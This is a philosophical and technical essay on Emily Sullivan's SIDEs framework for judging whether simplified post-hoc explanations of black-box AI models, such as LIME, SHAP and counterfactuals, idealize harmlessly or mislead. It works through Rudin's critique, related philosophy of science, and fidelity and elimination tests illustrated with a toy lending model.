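# Emily Sullivan's SIDEs framework for judging simplified explanations of AI models

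## The dispute over false explanations of black-box models

SIDEs, short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'", is a framework for judging explanations of AI decisions. Banks, hospitals and courts use black-box models, whose workings are too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built them. Researchers in explainable AI (xAI) develop methods meant to show why such a model gave a particular output. Most of these methods produce post-hoc explanations. A separate procedure runs after training and offers a simpler substitute for the black box, which it leaves unchanged. The substitute is usually partly false. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher who co-directs the Centre for Technomoral Futures and studies how AI changes explanation and scientific understanding, proposed SIDEs in 2024 as a way to tell when that falsehood does harm.

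*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) starts from two false scientific models. The ideal gas law, which dates from 1834, treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. They do interact, but the law still explains very well how gases behave. The other is a 2021 model of the spread of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, it cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at 5 km but let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. By Sullivan's account, this put too much of the blame on farms and too little on highways, and the cutoff was later removed.

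Philosophers of science call an intentional distortion of this kind an idealization, as distinct from an omission. The London Tube map omits most of the city, and it idealizes the tunnels by drawing bends as straight lines. The gas law and the nitrogen model both idealize, so falsehood can't be what separates them. The difference is plausibly whether the distorted thing mattered to the question. At low pressure and high temperature, particle interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature relate. But how far road nitrogen travels matters a lot to anyone deciding whether a farm or a highway is to blame. The same cutoff might have been harmless for someone who only wanted to know about the ground right next to the road.

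Sullivan's question is which of these two cases the explanations of black-box models resemble.

### How the main methods explain a decision

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that would explain the refusal by experiment. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a bit more income here and a bit less debt there, and runs each copy through the black box. It then fits a simple linear model to the answers, giving more weight to copies that resemble the real application. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

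$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the black box $f$ in the neighborhood $\pi_x$ of the application $x$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The winner is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the black box, in this case only near one application. Its weights serve as the explanation: debt counted heavily against the applicant, say, and income slightly in favor.

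Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP a year later in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, with the input features as the players. Suppose a loan model's average approval score is 0.50 with no information about the applicant, 0.40 given only the income, 0.45 given only the debt, and 0.10 given both. If income comes first, it lowers the score by 0.10 and debt then lowers it by another 0.30. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 0.05 and income then lowers it by another 0.35. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders and assigns −0.225 to income and −0.175 to debt. These add up to −0.40, the full change from 0.50 to 0.10.

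Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of scoring features meets three requirements. The scores must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after someone has fixed a value for every combination of features, and that this choice has consequences of its own. For example, most models can't run without a value for income, so SHAP fills in an average. A common shortcut computes that average as if income and debt were unrelated, which is not true of real applicants. The method therefore contains an idealization before anyone compares its output with the black box.

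LIME and SHAP are feature importance methods, which score how much each input contributed to a decision. A counterfactual explanation instead names a small change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant earning £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This explanation holds every other variable constant and does not describe the model's internal logic. It can also serve as recourse, or advice on what the person could feasibly do to get a different answer.

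### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

The best-known attack on surrogate explanations comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

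Fidelity measures how often a surrogate gives the same output as the black box. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong one time in ten, and Rudin concludes that people who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Even a surrogate with high fidelity can mislead, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could predict the scores quite well even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

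The central argument is strong against a surrogate meant to cover every case, but weaker against a local method. A LIME model could agree with the black box on every application similar to the one being explained, and the bank would still need the black box for all the others. Ribeiro and colleagues had conceded much the same point two years earlier, when they wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and asked only for local faithfulness. The 90% argument also depends heavily on users not knowing where the explanation is wrong. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure, so they use another equation there. LIME can estimate how well its linear model fits the altered copies and report that figure to the user. This helps somewhat, but the user still knows far less about where the explanation fails than physicists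 know about the limits of the gas law.

A theorem from May 2026 supports part of Rudin's premise. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation. Each of the four needs a mathematical stand-in:

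- An explanation $e$ is completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the AI's output probabilities from it to any desired precision.
- Performance is good if the AI gives the correct output $y$ a high probability $Q(y \mid x)$, so that $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ is small.
- The environment is complex if $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input, is large on average.
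- Interpretability has no agreed definition, so Suzuki and Wang use something it requires: the explanation has to be short.

For each input and output the theorem then states

$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L|e| + 2\log(L|e| + 1) \;\geq\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

where $|e|$ is the explanation's length in characters, $L$ is the most code symbols any one character takes up, and $c$ is a constant that depends on neither the AI nor the input. The intuition comes from data compression. If a text lets a computer work out the AI's probabilities, then that text plus a few extra symbols to pick out the right answer amounts to a program for producing the answer. It cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. When the right answers are complex, then, either the AI predicts them badly or the faithful explanation is long.

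This limit is real, but it applies only to complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness, which is all LIME aims for, to future work. Nobody can compute $C(y \mid x)$ in practice, so the claim that real tasks are complex enough for the limit to matter is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge. The theorem also barely restricts explanations of the loan decision. The shortest program that prints "deny" is tiny no matter how complicated the applicant's file is, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero and no useful explanation is ruled out. The limit matters for models that write text or draw images. For those models, Suzuki and Wang conclude nearly the opposite of what Rudin does, that we should accept incomplete explanations and explain the parts of the model's behavior that are important for the application.

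### Fleisher's reply, and where Sullivan goes further

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, had already defended incomplete explanations. He calls the complaint of Rudin and like-minded critics the rationalization objection, because they treat a post-hoc explanation like an excuse made up afterwards. He reconstructs it in three premises: the explanation model computes a different function from the black box, it matches the black box imperfectly, and an explanation with both defects probably gives no significant understanding.

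Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models routinely have both defects and people still learn from them. One of his examples concerns vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to neighbors that failed to find a meal. Biologists use a game-theoretic model to explain how this sharing could evolve. The model falsely assumes that the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually, but it isolates one pattern, the long-run benefit of returning favors, that a realistic model would obscure.

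He finds three marks of useful idealization in LIME. It simplifies, since a person could work through its linear equation with pen and paper. It flags what doesn't matter. For example, when LIME explains why a network labeled a photo "cat", it grays out the regions that made no important difference. And it focuses on one pattern among many, the effect of small changes to a particular input.

The first mark is easy to satisfy, as Fleisher says, because anyone can write down a simple and obviously false model. The second depends on the audience. A physicist who sees a gas law with no particle interactions knows that the zero is a deliberate fiction, but a loan applicant who sees a zero next to "postcode" can't tell whether the fiction is harmless. The third mark is the most awkward, because focusing can mean hiding things that affect the outcome, which is the purpose of the bat model but was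 the mistake in the nitrogen model. Fleisher treats all three marks only as evidence, and he adds that a model must also earn support in the usual ways, such as predicting well. He also concedes that feature importance methods often disagree with one another and that adversaries can fool them, so successful uses may be fairly rare at present. He concludes that no objection in principle should stop the research.

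Sullivan accepts the comparison with science but objects that Fleisher argues at the level of ideals. He shows that LIME aims to pick out the features that drove a decision, but he doesn't check whether it does. A good purpose and a deliberate simplification are not enough, because the Dutch modelers had both and their 5 km cutoff still does not count as a success.

Sullivan made a related proposal in earlier work on machine learning in science. Some philosophers doubt that an opaque model can help anyone understand the world, because its computations look nothing like the thing it models. Sullivan suggested replacing that worry with the "idealization failure hypothesis" that opaque models fail to provide understanding when their idealizations fail, whether or not the models resemble their targets. She left open what counts as such a failure. That work dealt with a model-world question, about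 how a model relates to the real situation it models. Explanations of black boxes mostly raise a model-model question, about how one model represents another. SIDEs is her attempt to describe failure in the model-model case.

### The part of Rudin's case that survives

Sullivan presents Rudin as opposing black boxes because the explanations of them are false. Her reply to that argument works, because if false models can explain how gases behave, falsehood alone doesn't disqualify LIME. But Rudin also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary, and that argument would hold even if every explanation were a flawless idealization.

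The claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of prior arrests, where Rudin finds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and repairing the data brought larger gains. For predicting arrests, Rudin compares COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs, with a machine-learned list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. COMPAS and the list have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS also has so many inputs that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain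 an error.

The COMPAS comparison is a little less damaging to complex models than it looks. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. So the example shows that secrecy didn't make the model more accurate, but not that three rules could replace a deep neural network. Fleisher reports that many developers see a significant advantage in deep networks for tasks such as translation and image recognition, though he agrees that there is strong reason to prefer a readable model when it is about as accurate.

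Rudin derives from this a possible legal rule that no one may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule so that the deployer would have to show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make such decisions. SIDEs does not address this proposal, because the framework applies once someone has decided to keep the black box and explain it.

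### The SIDEs workflow

Sullivan lays out four phases for that situation. An explanation method succeeds as an idealization if it meets the standard of each phase and the phases fit together. She calls any other outcome idealization failure.

1. Purpose: decide what the explanation is for, and whether that suits the setting.
2. Idealization practice: identify the kind of idealization the method uses, and justify it for that purpose.
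3. Ideals and rules: state the values behind that kind of idealization, turn them into a test, and run the test on the method.
4. User-facing explanations: check that what people see matches the purpose, and that they recognize its limits.

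## Choosing the purpose and the kind of idealization

Sullivan first asks what an explanation is for, because people use explanations of black-box models for very different purposes. Philosophers who study idealization in physics seldom ask this about models, because they assume that scientists want to understand something. An engineer at the bank may want to know why the loan model rejects so many self-employed applicants, while a rejected applicant may want to know how to get approved next time. The engineer's aim is epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge. Debugging a model and using it to learn about the world are also epistemic aims. Recourse, which the applicant wants, and fairness are ethical aims. Sullivan allows for other aims, such as complying with the law.

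In the purpose phase, the evaluator asks what the explanation does in this setting, what it should do, and what people need to know about the model for that purpose. The phase succeeds if the purpose is appropriate for the setting. Sullivan uses trust, which Ribeiro and colleagues gave as the motive for LIME, to show how this can go wrong. Patients often trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, and that trust can serve an ethical purpose. In other settings, people trust a decision only once they understand the reasoning. A LIME chart might reassure an applicant without helping them understand anything, so "trust" is too vague a purpose unless the evaluator specifies whether it requires understanding.

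"Appropriate" is a vague standard, and SIDEs has no test for it. Listing who will use the explanation helps. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Andrés Páez, 2024) does this for a model that predicts diabetes risk. The developers want to improve the model's performance. The person who enters the data wants to know that it is the right data, and the doctor wants to make a sound decision. Patients want to know which habits to change, and auditors look for unlawful criteria. One explanation may serve several of these people, but Sullivan warns that each added purpose can make success considerably harder.

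### The model and the world

The purpose also determines what the evaluator should compare the explanation with. To debug the loan model, an engineer needs to know how the explanation represents the black box (the model-model question). A medical researcher who wants to learn about a disease from a diagnostic model also needs to know how that model represents the disease (the model-world question). Recourse raises a model-world question too, because the applicant has to act in the real world.

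The two answers can differ widely for a credit model. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a black box on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and explained it with SHAP. A record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 features in importance, but the lender's own grade for the loan, which already reflects the applicant's credit history, ranked second. A rejection letter based on these scores wouldn't mention past defaults. Pratama and Tseng point out that the letter could describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

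Could a good enough model and a good enough explanation close this gap? Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that they could not. They write the situation as a chain,

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

in which the black box $h^*$ approximates the real phenomenon $f$, and the explanation $g^*$ approximates the black box. Scientists check the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check looks at how the phenomenon works inside, so passing both with a perfect score wouldn't show that the model works the same way.

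One of Oh and Jin's cases comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Explanations faithfully showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance, which exposed the problem. Oh and Jin then imagine a clue that never fails, such as a way of positioning sick patients that is the same at every hospital. A model that relied on the patient's position and one that relied on the lungs would make identical predictions on every available X-ray, so ordinary testing could not tell them apart. Someone would have to create an X-ray on which their predictions differ, for example by editing in signs of disease without changing the patient's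 position, and doing that requires already knowing something about the disease.

A simulation by Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, shows a mild version of the problem. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained several kinds of model that all predicted the scores with low error, and applied SHAP to each. In the formula, credit utilization matters slightly more than missed payments (25 against 24). SHAP gave utilization 24 and missed payments 22.4 for one model, but reversed their order for another, with 22.6 and 25.4. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds that SHAP can explain models differently even when their predictions agree. Conflicting explanations can't all be right about the world, even if each is faithful to its own model.

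Oh and Jin are convincing about proof but slightly underrate evidence. Each new hospital where a model keeps working rules out some misleading clues, making it more likely that the model bases its predictions on the lungs, even if testing could never rule out every such clue. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about a phenomenon, provided that theory or experiments support them. They also keep Sullivan's term "model-world" but replace "model-model" with Fleisher's "model-of-model", because the older term makes the explanation sound like a second model of the phenomenon. The change fits SIDEs well. An evaluator whose purpose is to understand a disease now knows to look for evidence from outside the chain.

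### Minimalist idealization and the ideal gas law

In the second phase, the evaluator asks how a method produces its distortions and whether that practice is well grounded in its domain and suits the purpose.

Sullivan's main candidate is minimalist idealization, an account she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A modeler starts with everything that influences an outcome and looks for the difference-makers, the factors on which the outcome depends. The model keeps those and may distort only the rest. The ideal gas law shows how this works:

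$$PV = nRT$$

Here $P$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ temperature and $R$ a constant. The law assumes that the particles don't interact, so each of the $N$ particles can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are. The number of possible arrangements therefore grows as $V^N$, and the law follows from that count in a few lines of statistical mechanics.

Real particles are usually far apart at low pressure, and at high temperature they move too fast for weak attractions to deflect them much. Physicists can check how little the interactions matter with the virial equation, which puts them back:

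$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + \frac{B(T)}{V_m} + \frac{C(T)}{V_m^2} + \dots$$

$V_m$ is the volume per mole of gas. The term with $B$ corrects for interactions between pairs of particles, the term with $C$ for groups of three, and so on. When the gas is thin, $V_m$ is large and the corrections almost vanish. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the first correction is about half a percent. Compressing the gas to a tenth of its volume raises this to about 5%. At high pressure, physicists switch to laws such as the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and the attraction between them.

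Physicists can remove the distortion in the ideal gas law by using a longer equation, so they don't have to assume the distortion is harmless or guess where it stops being harmless. Sullivan adds that the ideal law is still useful because it shows clearly that interactions between molecules hardly matter in a thin gas, which the longer equation obscures.

Researchers in xAI often describe their goal similarly, as cutting through the interactions of many features to the main reasons for a decision, such as an applicant's high debt. Fleisher had already argued that LIME has the characteristics of minimalist idealization. Sullivan adopts this idea only as a working hypothesis and evaluates LIME and SHAP as if they were attempts at minimalist idealization.

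### Where the comparison with gases is weak

The virial equation comes from a theory of what gases are made of. A neural network comes from a training procedure, and its equations contain no term that stands for debt or income. The nearest thing to a virial equation for a black box is probably the decomposition used by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*:

$$F(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

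Functional decomposition splits the model's output $F(x)$ into a constant, the effect of each feature alone, the extra effect of each pair, and so on. In a black box, the later terms may be as large as the earlier ones, unlike in the similar expansion for a thin gas, where they have to shrink.

Gas laws cover many gases in many containers, while a LIME explanation covers one applicant. Sullivan observes that science usually moves from particular cases to general patterns, whereas methods like LIME distort a model's general behavior to focus on one case. One applicant's explanation is a poor guide to the next one's. In the credit model that Pratama and Tseng built, income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, and the more common direction held for only 53% of them. This isn't necessarily an error, because a high income can mean something different with a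 small loan than with a large one.

An idealization is also supposed to be intentional. The designers of LIME chose to use a linear model, but nobody chose the errors that model makes about a particular applicant, which result from the fitting procedure. When a bank runs SHAP with its default settings, perhaps nobody there knows that the software treats income and debt as unrelated.

xAI may have its own kind of idealization. Sullivan suggests a "hasty generalization" practice built around very local explanations, but insists that researchers have to show why a new practice is legitimate, since declaring one isn't enough to make a method succeed. Without this requirement, any method that failed as a minimalist idealization could be accepted under a new name. So far the idea is only a suggestion, without the theory or the record of success that supports the gas law.

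### Páez's toy surrogates

Páez doubts that even the simplest surrogates of a whole black box are minimalist idealizations. He calls them toy surrogate models, after the very simple toy models that scientists use to start understanding a subject. His examples include a short decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a black box for predicting diabetes risk. In a user study, people answered questions about high-risk groups more accurately with the tree than with a list of rules.

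Páez argues that these trees and rules are not minimalist idealizations, because a minimalist idealization must capture the one true set of difference-makers, and the procedures that produce the trees and rules can return many equally accurate ones that use different features. They are also not Galilean idealizations, which scientists make to keep a calculation manageable and hope to remove later, because a surrogate with all its detail restored would be the black box again.

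The argument about many equally good models is weaker than it looks. Páez supports it with a remark by Letham and colleagues, who fitted rule lists directly to data, not to a black box. We often can't determine from data alone which of two equally accurate models is right. But a surrogate's target is a model the evaluator can usually experiment on. If one tree relies on cholesterol and another on age, the evaluator can change the cholesterol value in the black box's input and see whether the prediction changes. So even when many trees fit equally well, only some of them may use the features the black box depends on.

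Páez concludes that toy surrogates are tools, and that we should judge them by what people can do with them. They must approximate the black box "to a reasonable degree", and user studies must show that the intended users understand them. In Sullivan's terms, this amounts to proposing another practice, justified by successful use. It suits a patient who wants to know which habits matter. But a user study may measure how well people understand the tree, and they can understand it perfectly while it misrepresents the black box. Preventing this depends on how close an approximation must be to count as "reasonable", which Páez leaves to the context.

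### Several explanations at once

Sullivan's preferred remedy is multiple-model idealization, a category from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. Chemists, for example, use two contradictory theories to explain molecules. Valence bond theory assigns pairs of electrons to bonds between particular atoms, while molecular orbital theory spreads electrons over the whole molecule. Chemists keep both because neither is best at everything. Likewise, an evaluator could use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations together and expect less of each. Using several methods also makes manipulation harder. Sullivan reports that attacks designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

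For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about explanation methods that contradict each other. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings).

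Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they settle disagreements, and reported that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do. That figure is based on only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favorite method; five had no answer; and two suggested checking a measure such as fidelity.

Pratama and Tseng found the same problem more recently in their credit model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them so differently that the correlation between the rankings was not statistically significant. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

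Some of these conflicts are only apparent. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues, methods often measure different things, so asking which one is correct may make no sense. Herbinger and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model's output includes the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and $X_1$ averages zero. When both features equal 1, three methods give different values for the contribution of $X_1$, and none of the values is wrong. A method that looks at $X_1$ alone and averages over $X_2$ gives 0, because 3 and −3 cancel. A method that measures what $X_1$ adds once $X_2$ is known gives 3. SHAP divides the joint effect equally and gives 1.5.

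Herbinger and colleagues propose splitting the cases into regions in which such effects are small. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, all three methods give the same answer. Splitting the cases this way is much like finding the pressures at which the gas law works, and it may be the most promising way to justify feature importance methods as minimalist idealizations. It requires a few regions that people can understand, which a complicated model may not have. It also covers only disagreements that come from interactions or related features, not the random variation in LIME's samples.

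### Rules for combining explanations

Sullivan says that multiple-model idealization needs a rule for weighing the conflicting models when disagreement remains, but she doesn't supply one. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, which is a problem for the obvious rule of averaging them. *WISCA* (2025) therefore rescales all scores to lie between 0 and 1 before combining them, and *MESD* (2026) takes a weighted average, with weights that the user can choose or a computer can optimize. Neither rescaling nor weighting settles what the combined number measures. Pratama and Tseng averaged rescaled SHAP and LIME scores and concluded that the resulting order was an artifact of the rescaling. They recommend keeping the features on which the methods agree and giving them equal weight, which is more honest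 but doesn't show which feature mattered most. Li instead combines a set of explanations written in plain language and judges them by how well they match the true relationships in the data. That standard suits a model-world question, so it wouldn't help the engineer debugging the loan model.

The biologist Richard Levins wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies", meaning that we can trust a result more if several models reach it through different false assumptions. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) apply this idea to xAI methods and add two requirements. The methods must share a goal, and each must first be reliable by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Otherwise, the methods may agree and all be wrong. For example, Schuster and Boge cite a study in which many methods for highlighting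 the important parts of an image gave very similar results for trained networks and for untrained ones with random settings.

Sullivan's remedy is to use several methods, partly because each captures a different aspect of the black box or serves a different purpose, but methods with different goals can't confirm one another. LIME and SHAP have similar goals, but their errors are not very independent because both feed the black box altered inputs that may be unlike any real applicant. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a second explanation is meant to check the first or add to it.

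Even a good rule might not help the people affected by a decision. Sullivan cites research suggesting that several explanations at once can confuse and overload users, and concludes that multiple-model idealization might not be useful outside technical audits. An auditor has time to find out why LIME attributes an applicant's rejection to debt and SHAP attributes it to income, but the applicant has no such chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that someone in the applicant's position can't tell whether the difference is meaningful or an artifact of the methods.

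## Testing whether an explanation distorts only what does not matter

The third phase of SIDEs turns ideals, the values behind a kind of idealization, into tests, which Sullivan calls rules. The ideals of minimalist idealization are to keep the model simple and to isolate the difference-makers. Strevens's rule is an entailment test, in which a modeler removes or distorts factors as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the outcome. A method succeeds in this phase if the rule reflects the ideals well and the method passes an experiment based on that rule.

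The same ideal can lead to different rules, because philosophers disagree about what it means to make a difference. Strevens's test resembles logical deduction. Other accounts depend on what happens when someone intervenes on a factor, or on what would have happened without it. Sullivan bases three rules on Strevens's account to illustrate how to turn the ideal into a test.

### Map, elimination and prob

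Write $b$ for the black box and $e$ for the explanation model. Map requires them to give the same output for every input:

$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

A surrogate model has perfect fidelity if it gives the same output as the original model for every input. Researchers already measure how close surrogates come to this, but Sullivan objects that users usually want the reasons for a decision, and comparing outputs does not take into account which features the surrogate uses.

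Elimination does. Let $X$ be the full set of features in one case, and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The evaluator removes the irrelevant features in every combination $Y$ and checks that the black box's decision stays the same:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I_e$$

An explanation can pass for one applicant and fail for the next, so the evaluator has to repeat the test for each decision.

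Prob relaxes either rule by requiring it to hold with a probability above some threshold $t$:

$$P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$$

The paper's formula begins with "for all $x$", which leaves it unclear what is random, since any given applicant either passes or fails. The most natural reading is that the rule must hold for more than a fraction $t$ of inputs. Sullivan thinks prob could suit debugging. It suits applicants less well, because they may want the actual reason for the decision rather than the most probable one.

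### A lender with three flags

Suppose a lender's model takes only three yes-or-no flags as input: debt (D), late payments (L) and a high-risk postcode (P). It rejects anyone with the debt flag and anyone with both other flags. A surrogate uses only the debt flag.

| Applicant (D, L, P) | Lender's model | Surrogate | Elimination, removed flags become 0 | Elimination, removed flags take any value |
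|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | approve | approve | pass | fail |
| (0,0,1) | approve | approve | pass | fail |
| (0,1,0) | approve | approve | pass | fail |
| (0,1,1) | reject | approve | fail | fail |
| (1,0,0) | reject | reject | pass | pass |
| (1,0,1) | reject | reject | pass | pass |
| (1,1,0) | reject | reject | pass | pass |
| (1,1,1) | reject | reject | pass | pass |

The two models agree on seven of the eight inputs, or 87.5%. Map therefore fails, while prob(map) passes at $t = 0.8$ and fails at $t = 0.9$. This calculation gives every row equal weight. If a third of real applicants were of type (0,1,1), agreement would drop to 67%.

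The explanation passes the elimination test for applicant (1,1,1). The surrogate treats late payments and postcode as irrelevant, and setting either or both to 0 leaves the applicant rejected because of the debt. The explanation fails for (0,1,1), because setting either flag to 0 turns the rejection into an approval.

Passing the test shows less than it may seem to, because a rival explanation can pass too. For (1,1,1), "late payments and postcode" also passes, since the model still rejects the applicant when the debt flag is 0. An applicant who heard only about the debt could pay it off and get rejected again. Removing any one of the three flags still leaves the applicant rejected, so by the counterfactual standard none of them made a difference by itself.

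An explanation that names all three features also passes, because it leaves no features to remove. The ideal of simplicity therefore needs its own test. For example, an explanation could fail if it would still pass with one of its features dropped. This rules out naming all three features but allows both "debt" and "late payments and postcode", because neither late payments nor postcode is enough alone. Preferring the explanation with fewer features would favor "debt". But if the model rejected anyone with either debt or late payments, "debt" and "late payments" would tie, since each names one feature.

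SHAP raises a further difficulty because it produces scores, not a list of irrelevant features. If it compares (1,1,1) with an applicant who has no flags, it assigns 2/3 to debt and 1/6 to each of the other two flags. Elimination needs a cutoff to determine whether a score of 1/6 counts as irrelevant, and Sullivan doesn't give one.

The evaluator also has to choose a replacement value for each removed feature, as in SHAP. Setting a flag to 0 means assuming a clean record. If the evaluator tries every possible value instead, the surrogate passes for only four of the eight applicants. For instance, the model approves (0,0,0) but would reject the same person with the two "irrelevant" flags switched on. The choice is harder for a feature like income, because zero, the average and a random applicant's income are all defensible and could give different results.

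Exact map has the opposite fault of being so strict that almost nothing passes it. Even the ideal gas law, the classic example of a successful idealization, would fail because it is inaccurate at high pressure, so it seems odd to hold LIME to this standard. A fairer rule would state a range of inputs and a tolerable error, and require the explanation to match the model within those limits.

### Why map and elimination come apart

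Sullivan sees a tension between map, which covers all inputs, and elimination, which covers one decision. But suppose map really did hold for every possible input, including applications that nobody has ever submitted. The surrogate ignores the features in $Y$, so removing them can't change its output, and the black box always agrees with it:

$$b(X - Y) = e(X - Y) = e(X) = b(X)$$

The fidelity and elimination rules give different results mainly because evaluators measure fidelity on a sample. Suppose that in the lender's records, the applicants with the postcode flag are exactly those with the debt flag. A surrogate that used only postcode would match the lender's model on every record. Elimination would expose the surrogate for every rejected applicant, because clearing the debt and late-payment flags while leaving the postcode flag creates a kind of applicant missing from the records.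 Rudin's COMPAS example involved a similar correlation, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that such correlations can make an explanation misleading even when its fidelity is perfect.

Elimination can also miss errors, because it uses the surrogate's list of features but not its output. A surrogate that approved everyone with debt and rejected everyone else would get exactly the same results. This supports Sullivan's suggestion that a minimalist idealization may have to satisfy both rules.

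### The evidence that LIME and SHAP fail

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail map because neither matches the black box perfectly. They do better on prob(map), but she doubts that even 80% agreement is enough if the ideal is causal. Her figures come from an experiment in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). By her account, the best method approached 85% agreement and LIME often scored lower.

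Lakkaraju and colleagues trained several kinds of black box model on records of bail decisions, high school students and depression diagnoses, then summarized each model with if-then rules. They report detailed results for a five-layer neural network trained on data from about 33,000 people to predict depression. Their method, MUSE, reached about 80% fidelity with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions to match that.

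This is weak evidence about LIME and no evidence about SHAP, which the researchers didn't test. To make LIME comparable with the other methods, they replaced its linear models with sets of rules. They also measured agreement across a whole dataset, whereas LIME is designed to explain individual predictions. Fidelity rose with the length of the rules, so the 85% figure is partly a result of keeping the explanations short.

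For elimination, Sullivan relies on signs that the methods are unstable. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) studied three methods, not including LIME or SHAP, that score the importance of each pixel in an image. They added faint random noise to 512 photographs. The network's labels did not change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

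Ghorbani and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods wrong. The network's sensitivity changed when the noise was added, and the scores described it correctly both before and after. The lender's model behaves similarly. If the debt flag of applicant (1,1,1) is cleared, the model still rejects the applicant, but the right explanation changes from debt to late payments and postcode. An unstable explanation is a reason to run elimination on each case, but it doesn't show that any of the explanations would fail.

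The same caution applies to *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify heart traces. Networks that differed only in their random starting point performed about equally well, but their importance maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. As with the credit models in Li's simulation, each map could still accurately describe its own network.

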